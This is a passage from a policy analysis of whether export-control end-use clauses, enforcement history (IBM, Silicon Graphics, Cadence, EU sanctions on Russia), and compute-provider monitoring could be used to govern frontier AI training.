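Section 744.24 improves on the older end-use clauses by naming a use that matters for frontier AI and by not requiring anyone to prove what a model is for, except when a customer relies on the recommender exception. A rental company is also better placed than a chip seller to know the relevant facts, because it measures each customer's computing use for billing and deals with the customer throughout the rental. It can also switch off access. The customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are harder to establish, especially if the customer uses a front company, but they are easier to check than its intentions.

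But the clause covers only listed chips. Suppose an operator in Malaysia installs 163,000 chips with the H20's specifications and rents them all to the Chinese company in the test sale. Their combined TPP is about 386 million, 32 times the limit. The company tells both the chip seller and the operator that it will train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The seller and the operator then have all the knowledge the clause could require, but neither needs a licence under it because the chips fall outside 3A090. The supercomputer clause covers these chips, but it does not apply in Malaysia.

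BIS could fix this by adding entry 3A991 to section 744.24, as it has in the supercomputer clause. Sellers of cheaper chips would then have to investigate many more data centres, although the 12 million limit would exempt small ones. An operator would need 5,068 H20s to exceed it.

The limit brings back a problem that end-use clauses were supposed to avoid, because sellers can design products to fall just below it. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just below a per-chip limit, and a rental company can similarly offer Chinese customers a package of 750 H100s. The limit also doesn't cap total computation, since a customer that stays below it for four years can perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at a single provider. BIS could lower the limit as chips and training methods improve, but a customer that had split its work among 33 providers could respond by adding more providers.

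## How reliably catch-all clauses have been enforced

A customer that splits its computing among 33 providers is assuming that none of them will find out about the others, or that officials will not hear of it if one does. Its chance of success depends partly on how well governments have enforced older end-use and end-user clauses. An enforcement system is reliable if officials usually detect forbidden sales, can prove that the seller had the required knowledge, and impose penalties large enough to deter other sellers.

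Nobody knows how many forbidden sales take place, so a count of convictions cannot give a success rate. But individual cases show how officials learned of a sale, what evidence they had and how long they took.

### Computers for weapons laboratories

Two of the best-documented cases began in Russia in the 1990s. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the US Justice Department's account of how IBM's Russian subsidiary supplied Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The subsidiary and the laboratory began negotiating in early 1995. In February 1996 IBM applied to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. IBM planned to ship it from Germany, but the German government said in May that it would not approve the export.

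That same month the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, a Russian company affiliated with the laboratory's agent. Ofort wanted a network of a different RS/6000 model, joined by a fast switch. The subsidiary arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers for about $1.5 million, and trucks took them from the Netherlands to the laboratory in early October. The Commerce Department denied the original application in mid-October. In November one of the subsidiary's employees helped install the 16 machines, and Ofort ordered another for about $600,000.

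American officials learned of such sales from the buyer. According to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998), the investigation followed a January 1997 announcement by Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that his country had obtained high-performance computers from IBM and Silicon Graphics. The last IBM machine left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 a month after the announcement.

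Knowledge was easy to prove, because IBM had named the laboratory in its licence application. The subsidiary admitted that it had "reason to believe" the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reported that the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil-field research. In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and the maximum civil penalty of $171,000. Officials also banned it from exporting for two years but suspended the ban.

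Russia refused to return the machines. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* describes a later agreement under which 16 of them went to a civilian computing centre. Penalties for smaller offenders took longer and were much lower. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) records penalties of $40,000 for a Texas company that re-exported computers to Arzamas-16 in 1996 and $20,000 for a man who arranged transport for one of the shipments.

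Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, shipped four computers worth $650,000 to another weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in September 1996. It relied on a general licence that covered such machines only if the buyer was not a nuclear or military site, so whether the sale was legal depended on who the buyer was. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had promised to use the computers to model water pollution and the atmosphere and to study the safety of nuclear power plants.

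Milhollin (1997), in *Selling US Supercomputers*, told a congressional committee that only believers in fairy tales could accept Silicon Graphics' claim of ignorance about the laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. In May 1995, the Commerce Department's own guide to Russian defence sites had listed the laboratory's product as the "development of nuclear weapons". The White House had also refused IBM and Hewlett-Packard licences to sell it similar computers. Milhollin was a long-standing critic of relaxed controls, but the published guide makes the company's ignorance hard to excuse. He also argued that the general licence required the exporter to establish that the buyer qualified. On that view, officials had to prove only what Chelyabinsk-70 was, which was much easier than proving what Silicon Graphics had believed.

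The case still took more than six years. In 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It paid another $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to other countries. Officials suspended the ban on its exports to Russia, as they had for the IBM subsidiary.

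### Cadence and the university with two names

The Cadence case concerned a named user, China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS put the university on its Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed could simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary continued to supply chip-design hardware and software to the university, under the name Central South CAD Center, without the required licences until September 2020.

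The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes unusually direct evidence of knowledge. On the day the university was listed, Cadence's export control officer emailed employees that sales to it would need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019, an employee had a weekly email recalled to remove a reference to the Chinese army. Cadence staff had also installed equipment on the university's campus.

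The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) counts 56 illegal exports worth $45.3 million. It also lists two violations from late 2020 and early 2021, when Cadence transferred software and technology to Phytium, a chip company linked to the university. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty. After accounting for overlap, the criminal and civil penalties totaled just over $140 million.

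Cadence had not reported the sales voluntarily. It received only partial credit for cooperating, partly because it did not take the initiative in arranging interviews with certain employees in China. American investigators would have found it hard to question them without its help.

The three cases compare as follows:

| | IBM's Russian subsidiary | Silicon Graphics | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the sales | $2.1 million | $650,000 | $45.3 million |
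| Total penalty | $8.67 million | $1.18 million | Over $140 million |
| Penalty divided by sales | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| First illegal sale to resolution | Under 2 years | Over 6 years | Almost 10 years |
| Break-even chance of punishment | 12% | 27% | 16% |

The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that half of each sale was profit. For IBM's subsidiary, the calculation is:

Profit ÷ penalty = $1.05 million ÷ $8.67 million ≈ 12%

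A seller that cared only about money would expect to gain from such a sale if it thought its chance of punishment was below that figure. The calculation leaves out legal costs, lost reputation and the risk of losing the right to export, which make the sale less attractive. It also leaves out the long delay before any penalty, which makes the sale more attractive, and the different interests of companies and their staff. Employees of Cadence's subsidiaries earned commissions on sales, while the company paid the penalty years later.

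Sellers in the 1990s probably did not face a 12 or 27 per cent chance of punishment. Milhollin thought the Russian sales would probably have stayed secret if Mikhailov had not boasted about them. AI developers sometimes reveal their hardware, as DeepSeek did with V3, but a developer that had bought chips in breach of an end-use clause would have good reason not to.

### Smuggled chips and staged inspections

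The chip-smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 concern listed goods, so they cannot show whether an end-use clause works, but they do show how far a determined seller may go to defeat an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle chips to China and replaced equipment they had already sent on from a data centre with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

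If the servers are listed, an inspector who notices that the replicas do not work has exposed the deception, and the missing equipment is a reason to investigate. An unlisted server may be lawful in China, so even after finding one there, officials would have to establish what it was used for and what the seller knew when shipping it.

The way companies sell chips makes that knowledge harder to trace. NVIDIA sells some chips directly, some through server makers, and some through a few large distributors, which usually supply many smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under American law too, and BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting one abroad requires an extradition.

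### European investigations that led nowhere

European governments have had less success in court. *WMD-related Dual-use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (2013), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that prosecutions over goods for weapons of mass destruction had proved difficult in several EU countries. SIPRI's *Detecting, investigating and prosecuting export control violations* (2019) found that many member states had limited experience of such cases, and named catch-all controls as one reason the work was becoming more complex.

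The war in Ukraine led to far more investigations. *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by the campaigning coalition B4Ukraine, cites a law firm's count of more than 2,000 publicly announced sanctions investigations in the EU, Britain and Switzerland by April 2024. Journalists found only eight prison sentences for Russia-related sanctions crimes since 2022. Britain had opened over 250 investigations, but by November 2024 it had issued six fines for breaches of its Russian trade sanctions and prosecuted nobody. Five of those fines averaged £73,000.

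In Germany, regional prosecutors had opened more than 1,400 investigations by July 2024. Stuttgart prosecutors had closed 44 of their 52 cases without action, and Mainz prosecutors had closed 50 of 79. The Stuttgart office said suspects often lacked criminal intent because they had misunderstood what the embargo covered. In a typical case, an employee had sold goods to Russia illegally but had not gained personally, so prosecutors could not identify a motive.

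These figures cover all sanctions breaches, including sales of listed goods, so they do not measure enforcement of the EU's catch-all alone. If anything, they suggest that the catch-all would be even harder to enforce. Prosecutors struggled to show intent when the forbidden goods were on a published list, and under the catch-all they would also have to prove that the exporter was aware of how the goods would be used.

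### What officials can see

The EU's general enforcement figures look better. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states recorded 270 infringements of export control rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022) listed 78 breaches and 15 penalties for 2020. Some of the increase since 2020 may reflect better reporting, because the Commission introduced new data-collection rules in between. The figures do not separate breaches of the catch-all from breaches of the controls on listed items.

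The licensing data give a better indication of how much exporters use the catch-all. In 2024, member states issued individual licences worth €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", about 9 per cent of the value of all individual licences. That is too much trade to call the clause unused. But the category also covers "other" items and may include goods on national lists, so it does not measure catch-all licences alone. It also does not show how often exporters came forward themselves and how often officials intervened. Authorities refused 487 applications that year, or one for every 38 individual licences they issued. The report does not give the number of refusals for unlisted goods.

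The member states do not all apply the same test. B4Ukraine could not identify any that had adopted the optional test of grounds for suspicion, but the European Commission (2026) has since published information from member states on their use of it. A distributor with subsidiaries in two countries may therefore have to notify the authorities about a suspicious order in one but not the other.

Member states reported the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls in 2024, and 1,353 compliance audits. Auditors can easily select companies that hold licences or have registered to use a general licence. A company that exports only unlisted goods may have neither a licence nor a registration, so auditors may never notice it.

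The United States has a dedicated enforcement office within BIS, but a congressional investigation in December 2024 found it badly equipped. According to B4Ukraine's summary of the findings, the office had not upgraded its computer systems since 2006, did most of its analysis in Microsoft Excel, and could not search its own export licences. It had 11 staff to check abroad whether goods had been diverted. In June 2022 BIS publicly named Armenia and Georgia as places from which goods were reaching Russia, and the four largest American chip companies' exports to the two countries more than doubled between 2021 and 2022. BIS carried out only five such checks in Armenia in 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia.

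Avellar and Grunewald note that the administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but they doubt this would completely close the gap. The request is a tenth of the charge NVIDIA took on its unsold H20s in 2025.

Officials have some information about unlisted goods because exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and BIS can consult these filings. The filings could show that a small trading company had suddenly bought thousands of chips, but not what it intended to do with them. They would also miss chips that a factory in Taiwan shipped directly to a customer in Malaysia.

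### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia is the largest recent test of the European catch-all, because its weapons makers rely on ordinary Western electronics and machine tools. The EU has had an arms embargo on Russia since 2014, so the catch-all's military end-use clause already applied to exports to Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

B4Ukraine investigated several exporters using trade records and had lawyers review the evidence. One exporter, a manufacturer in an EU country, made an unlisted navigation component that cost a few hundred euros. Investigators had been recovering the component from Russian military surveillance drones since at least 2016. In 2019 researchers told the manufacturer about this, and it checked its records and found it had sold the part in 2012 to a Russian distributor. The distributor had said the goods were for "educational" use.

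The United States had sanctioned the distributor in 2016, and public records showed that it regularly supplied the Russian defence ministry. The manufacturer nevertheless sent it dozens more of the components in 2020 and 2021. The manufacturer also received lists of the distributor's customers, one of which made both armed and civilian drones. B4Ukraine concluded that the manufacturer could arguably continue shipping without notifying anyone, because none of this proved that the next shipment was for a weapon.

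An American exporter with the same information on file might well have met the broader US definition of knowledge, so the difference between the two standards mattered in practice. But the component had turned up in drones for years before anyone asked the manufacturer about it, and a lower standard would not have led anyone to ask sooner.

Swiss exporters had even more freedom. Swiss law has a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction but none for conventional weapons, so a company could apparently send unlisted parts to Russia even if it knew they were for a missile. A Swiss manufacturer kept selling satellite-positioning modules to a Russian distributor until February 2022, although researchers had told it in 2019 that they had found its modules in military drones. After the direct sales stopped, the distributor got the modules from companies in 13 countries and territories. One module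 from a drone used in Ukraine in mid-2023 had a manufacturing date of about May 2022.

The EU responded mainly with new lists. It banned exports to Russia of two broad groups of goods, defined by customs codes, and named hundreds of Russian companies. The European Commission also worked with Japan, Britain and the United States on a list of Common High Priority Items, which includes goods found in Russian weapons on the battlefield.

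The new lists also had gaps. In August 2022 an Italian company sent machine-tool parts to a Russian supplier of the defence industry, declaring them under six customs codes, only one of which was then on an EU sanctions list. The EU later added two more, but had still not banned two others when B4Ukraine wrote its report. The buyer was on an EU list of military companies, but for most companies on that list the restriction applied only to goods that were also listed.

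Sellers could also change how they described their goods. A maker of measuring systems sent equipment from the EU to a broker in Turkey under general customs codes. A few days later, the broker sent a similar shipment to the manufacturer's subsidiary in Russia under codes for machine-tool parts that the EU had banned. The authorities would not have seen a banned code on the first shipment's export documents.

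### When a catch-all becomes a list

Governments have repeatedly turned to lists after first relying on sellers' knowledge. In early 1996, American nuclear experts asked the Commerce Department to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China. Milhollin testified that the department refused because US policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries. Two of Russia's best-known weapons laboratories received American computers that autumn. By 2015, BIS was explicitly naming a Chinese military university.

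BIS has also moved towards list-like rules for chips. It turned its August 2022 letters to NVIDIA and AMD into entry 3A090 within six weeks, and its presumption for foundries now works much like a list entry for Chinese designs. Its guidance on knowledge has become more like a form. In May 2025, BIS suggested that chip sellers collect each customer's business licence, headquarters address and intended use, along with a signed certificate. A seller can collect all of this without making a difficult judgement about the customer, though BIS also told sellers to check the answers for errors and contradictions.

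European law combines the two methods in Article 10, which lets one member state base notices to exporters on another's national list. The Commission published its first compilation of these lists in October 2023, as SIPRI notes. The compilation included Spanish and Dutch controls on emerging technologies, and the Commission added French controls a year later.

Regulators made some of these changes because knowledge is hard to prove. That was largely the reason in the foundry case, where BIS explained that manufacturers could not reliably check what designers told them. In other cases, regulators had different reasons. The August 2022 letters bound only two companies, whereas a list entry applies to every seller. Officials compiled the priority goods for Russia partly from weapons wreckage, which gave them information they lacked before the war.

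Politics also made lists the easier choice in Europe. In 2016, the Commission proposed a lower knowledge threshold and more demanding checks on customers. Governments that were worried about their technology industries resisted, and most of the proposal was dropped. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU could ban more goods quickly under its sanctions law, but amending the catch-all would have meant reopening a five-year argument that had just ended.

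Proof is therefore an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. A customs officer can check a code against a list but cannot inspect an exporter's state of mind. Lists also let BIS rely on strict liability for civil penalties. The closed files in Stuttgart suggest that lists help less in criminal cases, where prosecutors may still have to prove intent.

A list can also make an end-user clause easier to enforce. Once BIS had named the Chinese university, investigators had to prove that Cadence knew who the customer was, rather than what Cadence thought its software would be used for. The emails about the alias proved that knowledge. Similarly, the Commerce Department's 1995 guide made it harder for Silicon Graphics to plead ignorance. A list's weakness is that the customer can adopt a new name. Cadence stopped supplying the alias in 2020, but then let the alias transfer its contracts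 to Phytium, which BIS did not list until April 2021.

For AI chips, the obvious entities to name are data centres and developers. If BIS named a company that was training large models, the seller of an unlisted chip would have to recognise the customer rather than predict what it would train. But BIS would first have to find the company and then track its new subsidiaries.

### Sales that never took place

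Defenders of catch-all clauses can object that court cases are the wrong measure. If a salesperson asks an awkward question and the buyer disappears, the clause has worked, but no court case results. On this view, companies do most of the enforcement, and officials mainly have to keep them worried about violating the rules.

Some evidence supports this. IBM and Hewlett-Packard applied for licences to sell to Russian weapons laboratories, and the government stopped those sales. The €3.2 billion in European licences for other and unlisted goods also suggests that many exporters deal with the authorities when no list entry requires them to. Even Cadence eventually stopped a sale on its own when an internal review led it to freeze business with Phytium in March 2021, a month before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List. Cadence had not yet transferred any of the hardware in the contracts.

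However, blocking one sale does little if the buyer can get a similar product elsewhere. While officials were refusing the licence applications, the two Russian laboratories obtained 21 computers, 17 from IBM's subsidiary and four from Silicon Graphics. The clause delayed the buyers by months at most, and it put Hewlett-Packard at a disadvantage for seeking permission first. The European manufacturer of navigation components made an inquiry in 2019 but then carried on selling.

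A buyer could easily find another seller for four computers, but would have more trouble replacing a withdrawn order for 163,000 AI chips, because few companies can supply so many and most of them have a lot to lose. The argument from withdrawn sales is therefore more plausible for large orders of chips than for drone parts, as long as the buyer cannot get as many chips from dozens of small resellers.

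The available statistics don't show how often exporters withdraw from a sale after asking the buyer a question, because the Commission's annual report covers only licences, refusals, infringements and penalties. The number of licences that EU authorities refused fell from 813 in 2022 to 487 in 2024. Exporters may have become more careful about the customers they accepted, or the sanctions on Russia may have ended trade that used to produce refusals.

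## Whether the clauses could reach frontier training

Catching breaches is only one of the things that would have to go right before an end-use clause could control frontier training. The case for relying on such a clause is an argument with six premises:

1. A developer cannot do frontier training without chips or rented computing power from someone else.
2. The supplier knows what the developer will do with them, or can find out.
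3. The supplier is subject to the law of the state that wants control.
4. Supplying the chips or computing power counts as an export, or as some other act that the state licenses.
5. The state can describe the forbidden use clearly enough for suppliers to obey.
6. Officials discover breaches often enough to deter suppliers.

The six premises show that a developer cannot do frontier training without the state's permission only if all six are true of that developer. Each is true of many developers, but those that fit one premise best often fail another. Even if each premise held for nine training runs in ten, independently of the rest, all six would hold for only about half of the runs (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

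### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100s or their equivalent:

| Developer | Capacity used (median estimate) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
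| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which together account for 48 per cent of the total, own very little of the hardware they use. The estimates are rough, with a range for Google DeepMind of 1.0 to 2.5 million. But The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* clearly shows the scale of renting, describing agreements with SpaceX, Google and others.

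The other three developers seem to undermine the first premise, since they mostly use their parent companies' chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and TPUs provide about three quarters of that, so nearly a fifth of the total is chips Google designed for itself. Renting may also become less common. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

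However, a company that owns its chips still had to get them from someone. Google relies on outside factories, mostly in Taiwan, to make its TPUs. The premise therefore still holds, but a supplier that sells chips can refuse only until they are delivered, whereas one that rents them out can refuse at any point in the training run.

### What a supplier can find out

A chip seller knows the size of an order, but size is weak evidence of what the chips are for. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Orders for frontier training need not be unusually large either. The 120-day run of 10²⁶ operations in earlier sections took 24,400 H100s, which is 1.4 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A company might order as many to run a popular chatbot.

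The seller can check whether the customer's stated purpose fits its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate that check's effectiveness as low, because a buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify the order.

A compute-rental company can learn much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them, reports that billing records show which hardware a customer used and for how long, and that customers can hardly falsify this. Providers also monitor a cluster's power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, so a provider may be surer of how much computing a customer uses than of who the customer is. Section 744.24, the November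 2026 rule on data centres, depends on both.

A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from those records. For 740 H100s running for 120 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate:

740 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 10.37 million seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That figure is an upper limit on any single job the customer ran there, whatever the job was.

Recent experiments suggest that a provider could also tell whether the job was training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 workloads on nine types of NVIDIA chip and recorded measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the model or its data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,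 clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models new to their software. Both methods are less reliable when someone disguises the work.

Even small error rates matter when training is rare. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, then at Rahman and Tajdari's rates it would catch 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 900. Those false flags are tolerable if the provider only asks the customer about a flagged job, but not if it reports the job straight to the government. A correct flag shows only that the customer is training something, so the provider would also need the estimate of total computation to pick out the large runs.

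These methods work best when the customer does not control the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a company running its own chips controls all the software on them and could feed a regulator false readings, unless the chips were protected against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem, but someone has to be allowed into the building to attach it. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for rented computing power and weak for chips already delivered.

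### Which suppliers the United States controls

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The United States can give orders to all five. None of them is European, so the same clause would give the EU much less influence over the rental market.

The customers that American officials worry about tend to rent chips from other companies. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes a practice known as "train abroad, infer at home". People in the data-centre business say in the article that many Chinese AI companies train on rented chips in South-East Asia, because renting abroad was mostly lawful, and serve their customers from data centres in China. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the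 Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training on a cluster of NVIDIA GB300s in Thailand. Data-centre capacity under contract in the Malaysian state of Johor has risen from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

These operators are outside American jurisdiction but depend on American chips. The November 2026 rule had a visible effect within days. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the government's position on 18 November, two days after BIS made the rule public. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that NVIDIA had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments.

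American officials can block new chip deliveries to a foreign data centre much more easily than they can stop it using chips already installed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the November 2023 licence requirement for chips going to companies from arms-embargoed countries. But according to Mondaq, BIS let genuine data-centre operators that were already using such chips continue "until further notice". BIS evidently thought it might have the power to stop them, at least where an earlier shipment had broken the rules, but chose not to use it.

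### A state's own developers

An American laboratory that rents chips in Texas from an American cloud company satisfies the first three premises better than almost any foreign developer, because it needs a supplier, the supplier keeps detailed records, and both are under American law. But no chip leaves the country, so there is no export. There is also no export when Google DeepMind trains on Google's TPUs in the United States.

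The main structural limit of the model is that export clauses regulate transfers, and training is not a transfer. A transfer occurs when goods, software or technology cross a border or, under the EAR, change hands or change use inside a foreign country. All five developers in Epoch AI's table are American, and an American end-use clause would not cover their training at home, however broadly BIS worded it. The EU's clauses have the same limit because they also apply to exports.

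Renting compute to foreigners is a smaller problem than domestic training, because Congress could require a licence for remote access itself, as the pending bills would. If Congress required a licence for American companies to train models in Texas, it would be regulating domestic industry, and the law would no longer be an export control in any useful sense.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic affected an American developer, but it restricted only who could use two finished models, and Anthropic could have gone on training others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that legal commentators called it the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The letter also covered foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices, and that could become a constraint on domestic training. If BIS treated showing a training method to a foreign engineer as an export, a laboratory with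 many foreign staff might need licences to run its own projects, though not for a project staffed entirely by Americans.

Other countries' export controls could also apply to American developers. A shipment of TPUs from Taiwan to Texas is a Taiwanese export, so Taiwan could in principle require a licence for chips intended for frontier training. It seems very unlikely to do so, because it depends on American protection.

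Export clauses bind only the developers that need another country's chips. Someone who wants to keep frontier models out of a rival's hands may not consider this a gap. But if several governments agreed to limit frontier training everywhere, the clauses would not be enough. China would be right to ask what restrictions applied to OpenAI, and the United States would have to impose them through domestic law.

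### Saying what is forbidden

Any definition of frontier training as an end use either relies on a threshold that will go out of date or covers many harmless projects. The way developers divide their computing power makes the problem worse. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research and development computing in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A clause limited to training the final model would miss most of this work. If the clause also covered experiments, suppliers would have to guess which ones were leading to a frontier model.

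Research and development can also take up most of a developer's computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers.

BIS has tried once to combine a knowledge test with a training threshold. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which it never enforced, would have added a red flag for compute rental companies that helped customers from certain countries train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Rental companies often could not have applied this threshold, because a customer using several clouds might be the only one that knew how many operations the training took in total.

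A defender of the model can reply that suppliers do not need a precise description of frontier training, because they can follow a rule to ask officials first whenever a customer from a listed country wants more than a certain amount of computing power for AI. Section 744.24 broadly works this way. The fifth premise is therefore sound for rules based on volume, although such rules also cover many projects that nobody wants to stop. The premise is doubtful for a rule that depends on what the developer is trying to build.

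### Finding breaches

In the older cases, officials often found out by luck or years too late, which is a good reason to doubt the last premise. The best reply is that the market for large amounts of computing power is concentrated, so officials have fewer companies to watch. They could also check quantities instead of intentions. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that add up the computation each provider supplies to each customer, and consider these more effective than checking a customer's line of business. Accredited private auditors could receive the reports, which would help because BIS is short of staff.

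Companies' behaviour in November 2026 suggests that large, visible firms take these rules seriously. Four days before BIS made its rule public, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent capacity outside China because they feared new American restrictions. They would have had less reason to hurry if they had planned to ignore the restrictions. NVIDIA's pause in shipments is further evidence that large firms take the rules seriously. But neither example is much evidence of how a small reseller with little to lose would behave, and the rush shows how customers can stock up when they expect a rule.

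### Five cases

The table compares three rules. The first is the American clauses as they stood in early December 2026. The second is a hypothetical American clause that requires a licence to supply chips or rented computing power, listed or not, to any foreign developer that the supplier knows will use them for frontier training. The third is the declaration rule sketched earlier, under which operators report every site above 12 million TPP or 10 megawatts.

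| Case | Existing clauses | Imagined clause | Declaration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large order of chips below the limit | Covered if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China; not covered for a site in Malaysia | Covered if the seller knows the purpose | Site reported if the host country has the rule |
| Demand split among several foreign cloud providers | Not covered if each provider stays below 12 million TPP and knows only its own share | Covers only providers that know about the project | Large sites reported in countries with the rule, but not their shared customer |
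| A laboratory training on its own chips at home | Not covered | Not covered | Site reported |
| A Chinese developer using Chinese chips in China | Covers some Huawei chips on paper, with little prospect of enforcement | No supplier under American control | Site reported only if China adopts the rule |
| Unlisted chips bought for inference in Malaysia, later used for reinforcement learning | Not covered | No licence at the sale; one needed for the change of use | Site reported from the start, but not the change |

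Whether the imagined clause covers the large order depends on what the buyer says. If the company in the test sale had said it wanted to run a chatbot, the seller would probably have had no knowledge of a forbidden use, since many large orders are for that purpose. A declaration would show the same computing power and electricity use in either case.

The split order is hard to catch under any of the rules. If 33 providers share the 10²⁶ run, each one's records show only the 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations calculated above, less than a third of the EU's threshold for a single model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform like those that banks use to share signs of fraud. A declaration would be based on all the chips at a site, so a large data centre would have to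 report even if this customer rented only a small part of it. But a form like the chemical treaty's would not name customers, so officials would see 33 ordinary cloud businesses.

Declaration rules work best when the laboratory is in the country that imposes them, and governments have some experience with such rules. Heim and colleagues mention an EU directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance. The chips alone at the site with 24,400 H100s would draw 34 times that much power. Ansari also regards the cluster reports required by Executive Order 14110 as evidence that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead the government.

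The Chinese developer with Chinese chips has a supplier, but that supplier answers to Beijing. BIS's presumption about Huawei's chips applies in theory to anyone who uses them, but American officials have no realistic way to stop a data centre in China from using them. They might still be able to find the data centre. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, though not what the chips are computing. China's own export controls would not restrain the developer either. Woodward and Rogoyski think China could use them to restrict future models from its companies, but that would limit who received the models without preventing the companies from training them.

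In the inference case, everyone may have been honest at the time of the sale. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, so about 870,000 H100 equivalents were serving customers. Diverting less than 3 per cent of those would provide the 24,400 needed for the 10²⁶ run. The imagined clause would treat the change of use as a transfer, but the developer might be the only party that knew about it, and it would have to apply for a licence against its own interest.

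A rental company would have a better chance of noticing the change from inference to training, though reinforcement learning would be hard for its tools to detect because it looks much like serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings did not include reinforcement learning. The operator's declaration would give the right number of chips throughout, but it might still list "inference" as the main activity a year after the training began.

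## Combining declarations with end-use clauses

In the Malaysian inference case, officials would not have learned from either a declaration rule or an end-use clause alone that the use of the chips had changed. A government with both could use dated facts from declarations and customer reports to prove what a supplier knew, then use the clause to stop a shipment or rental because of those facts.

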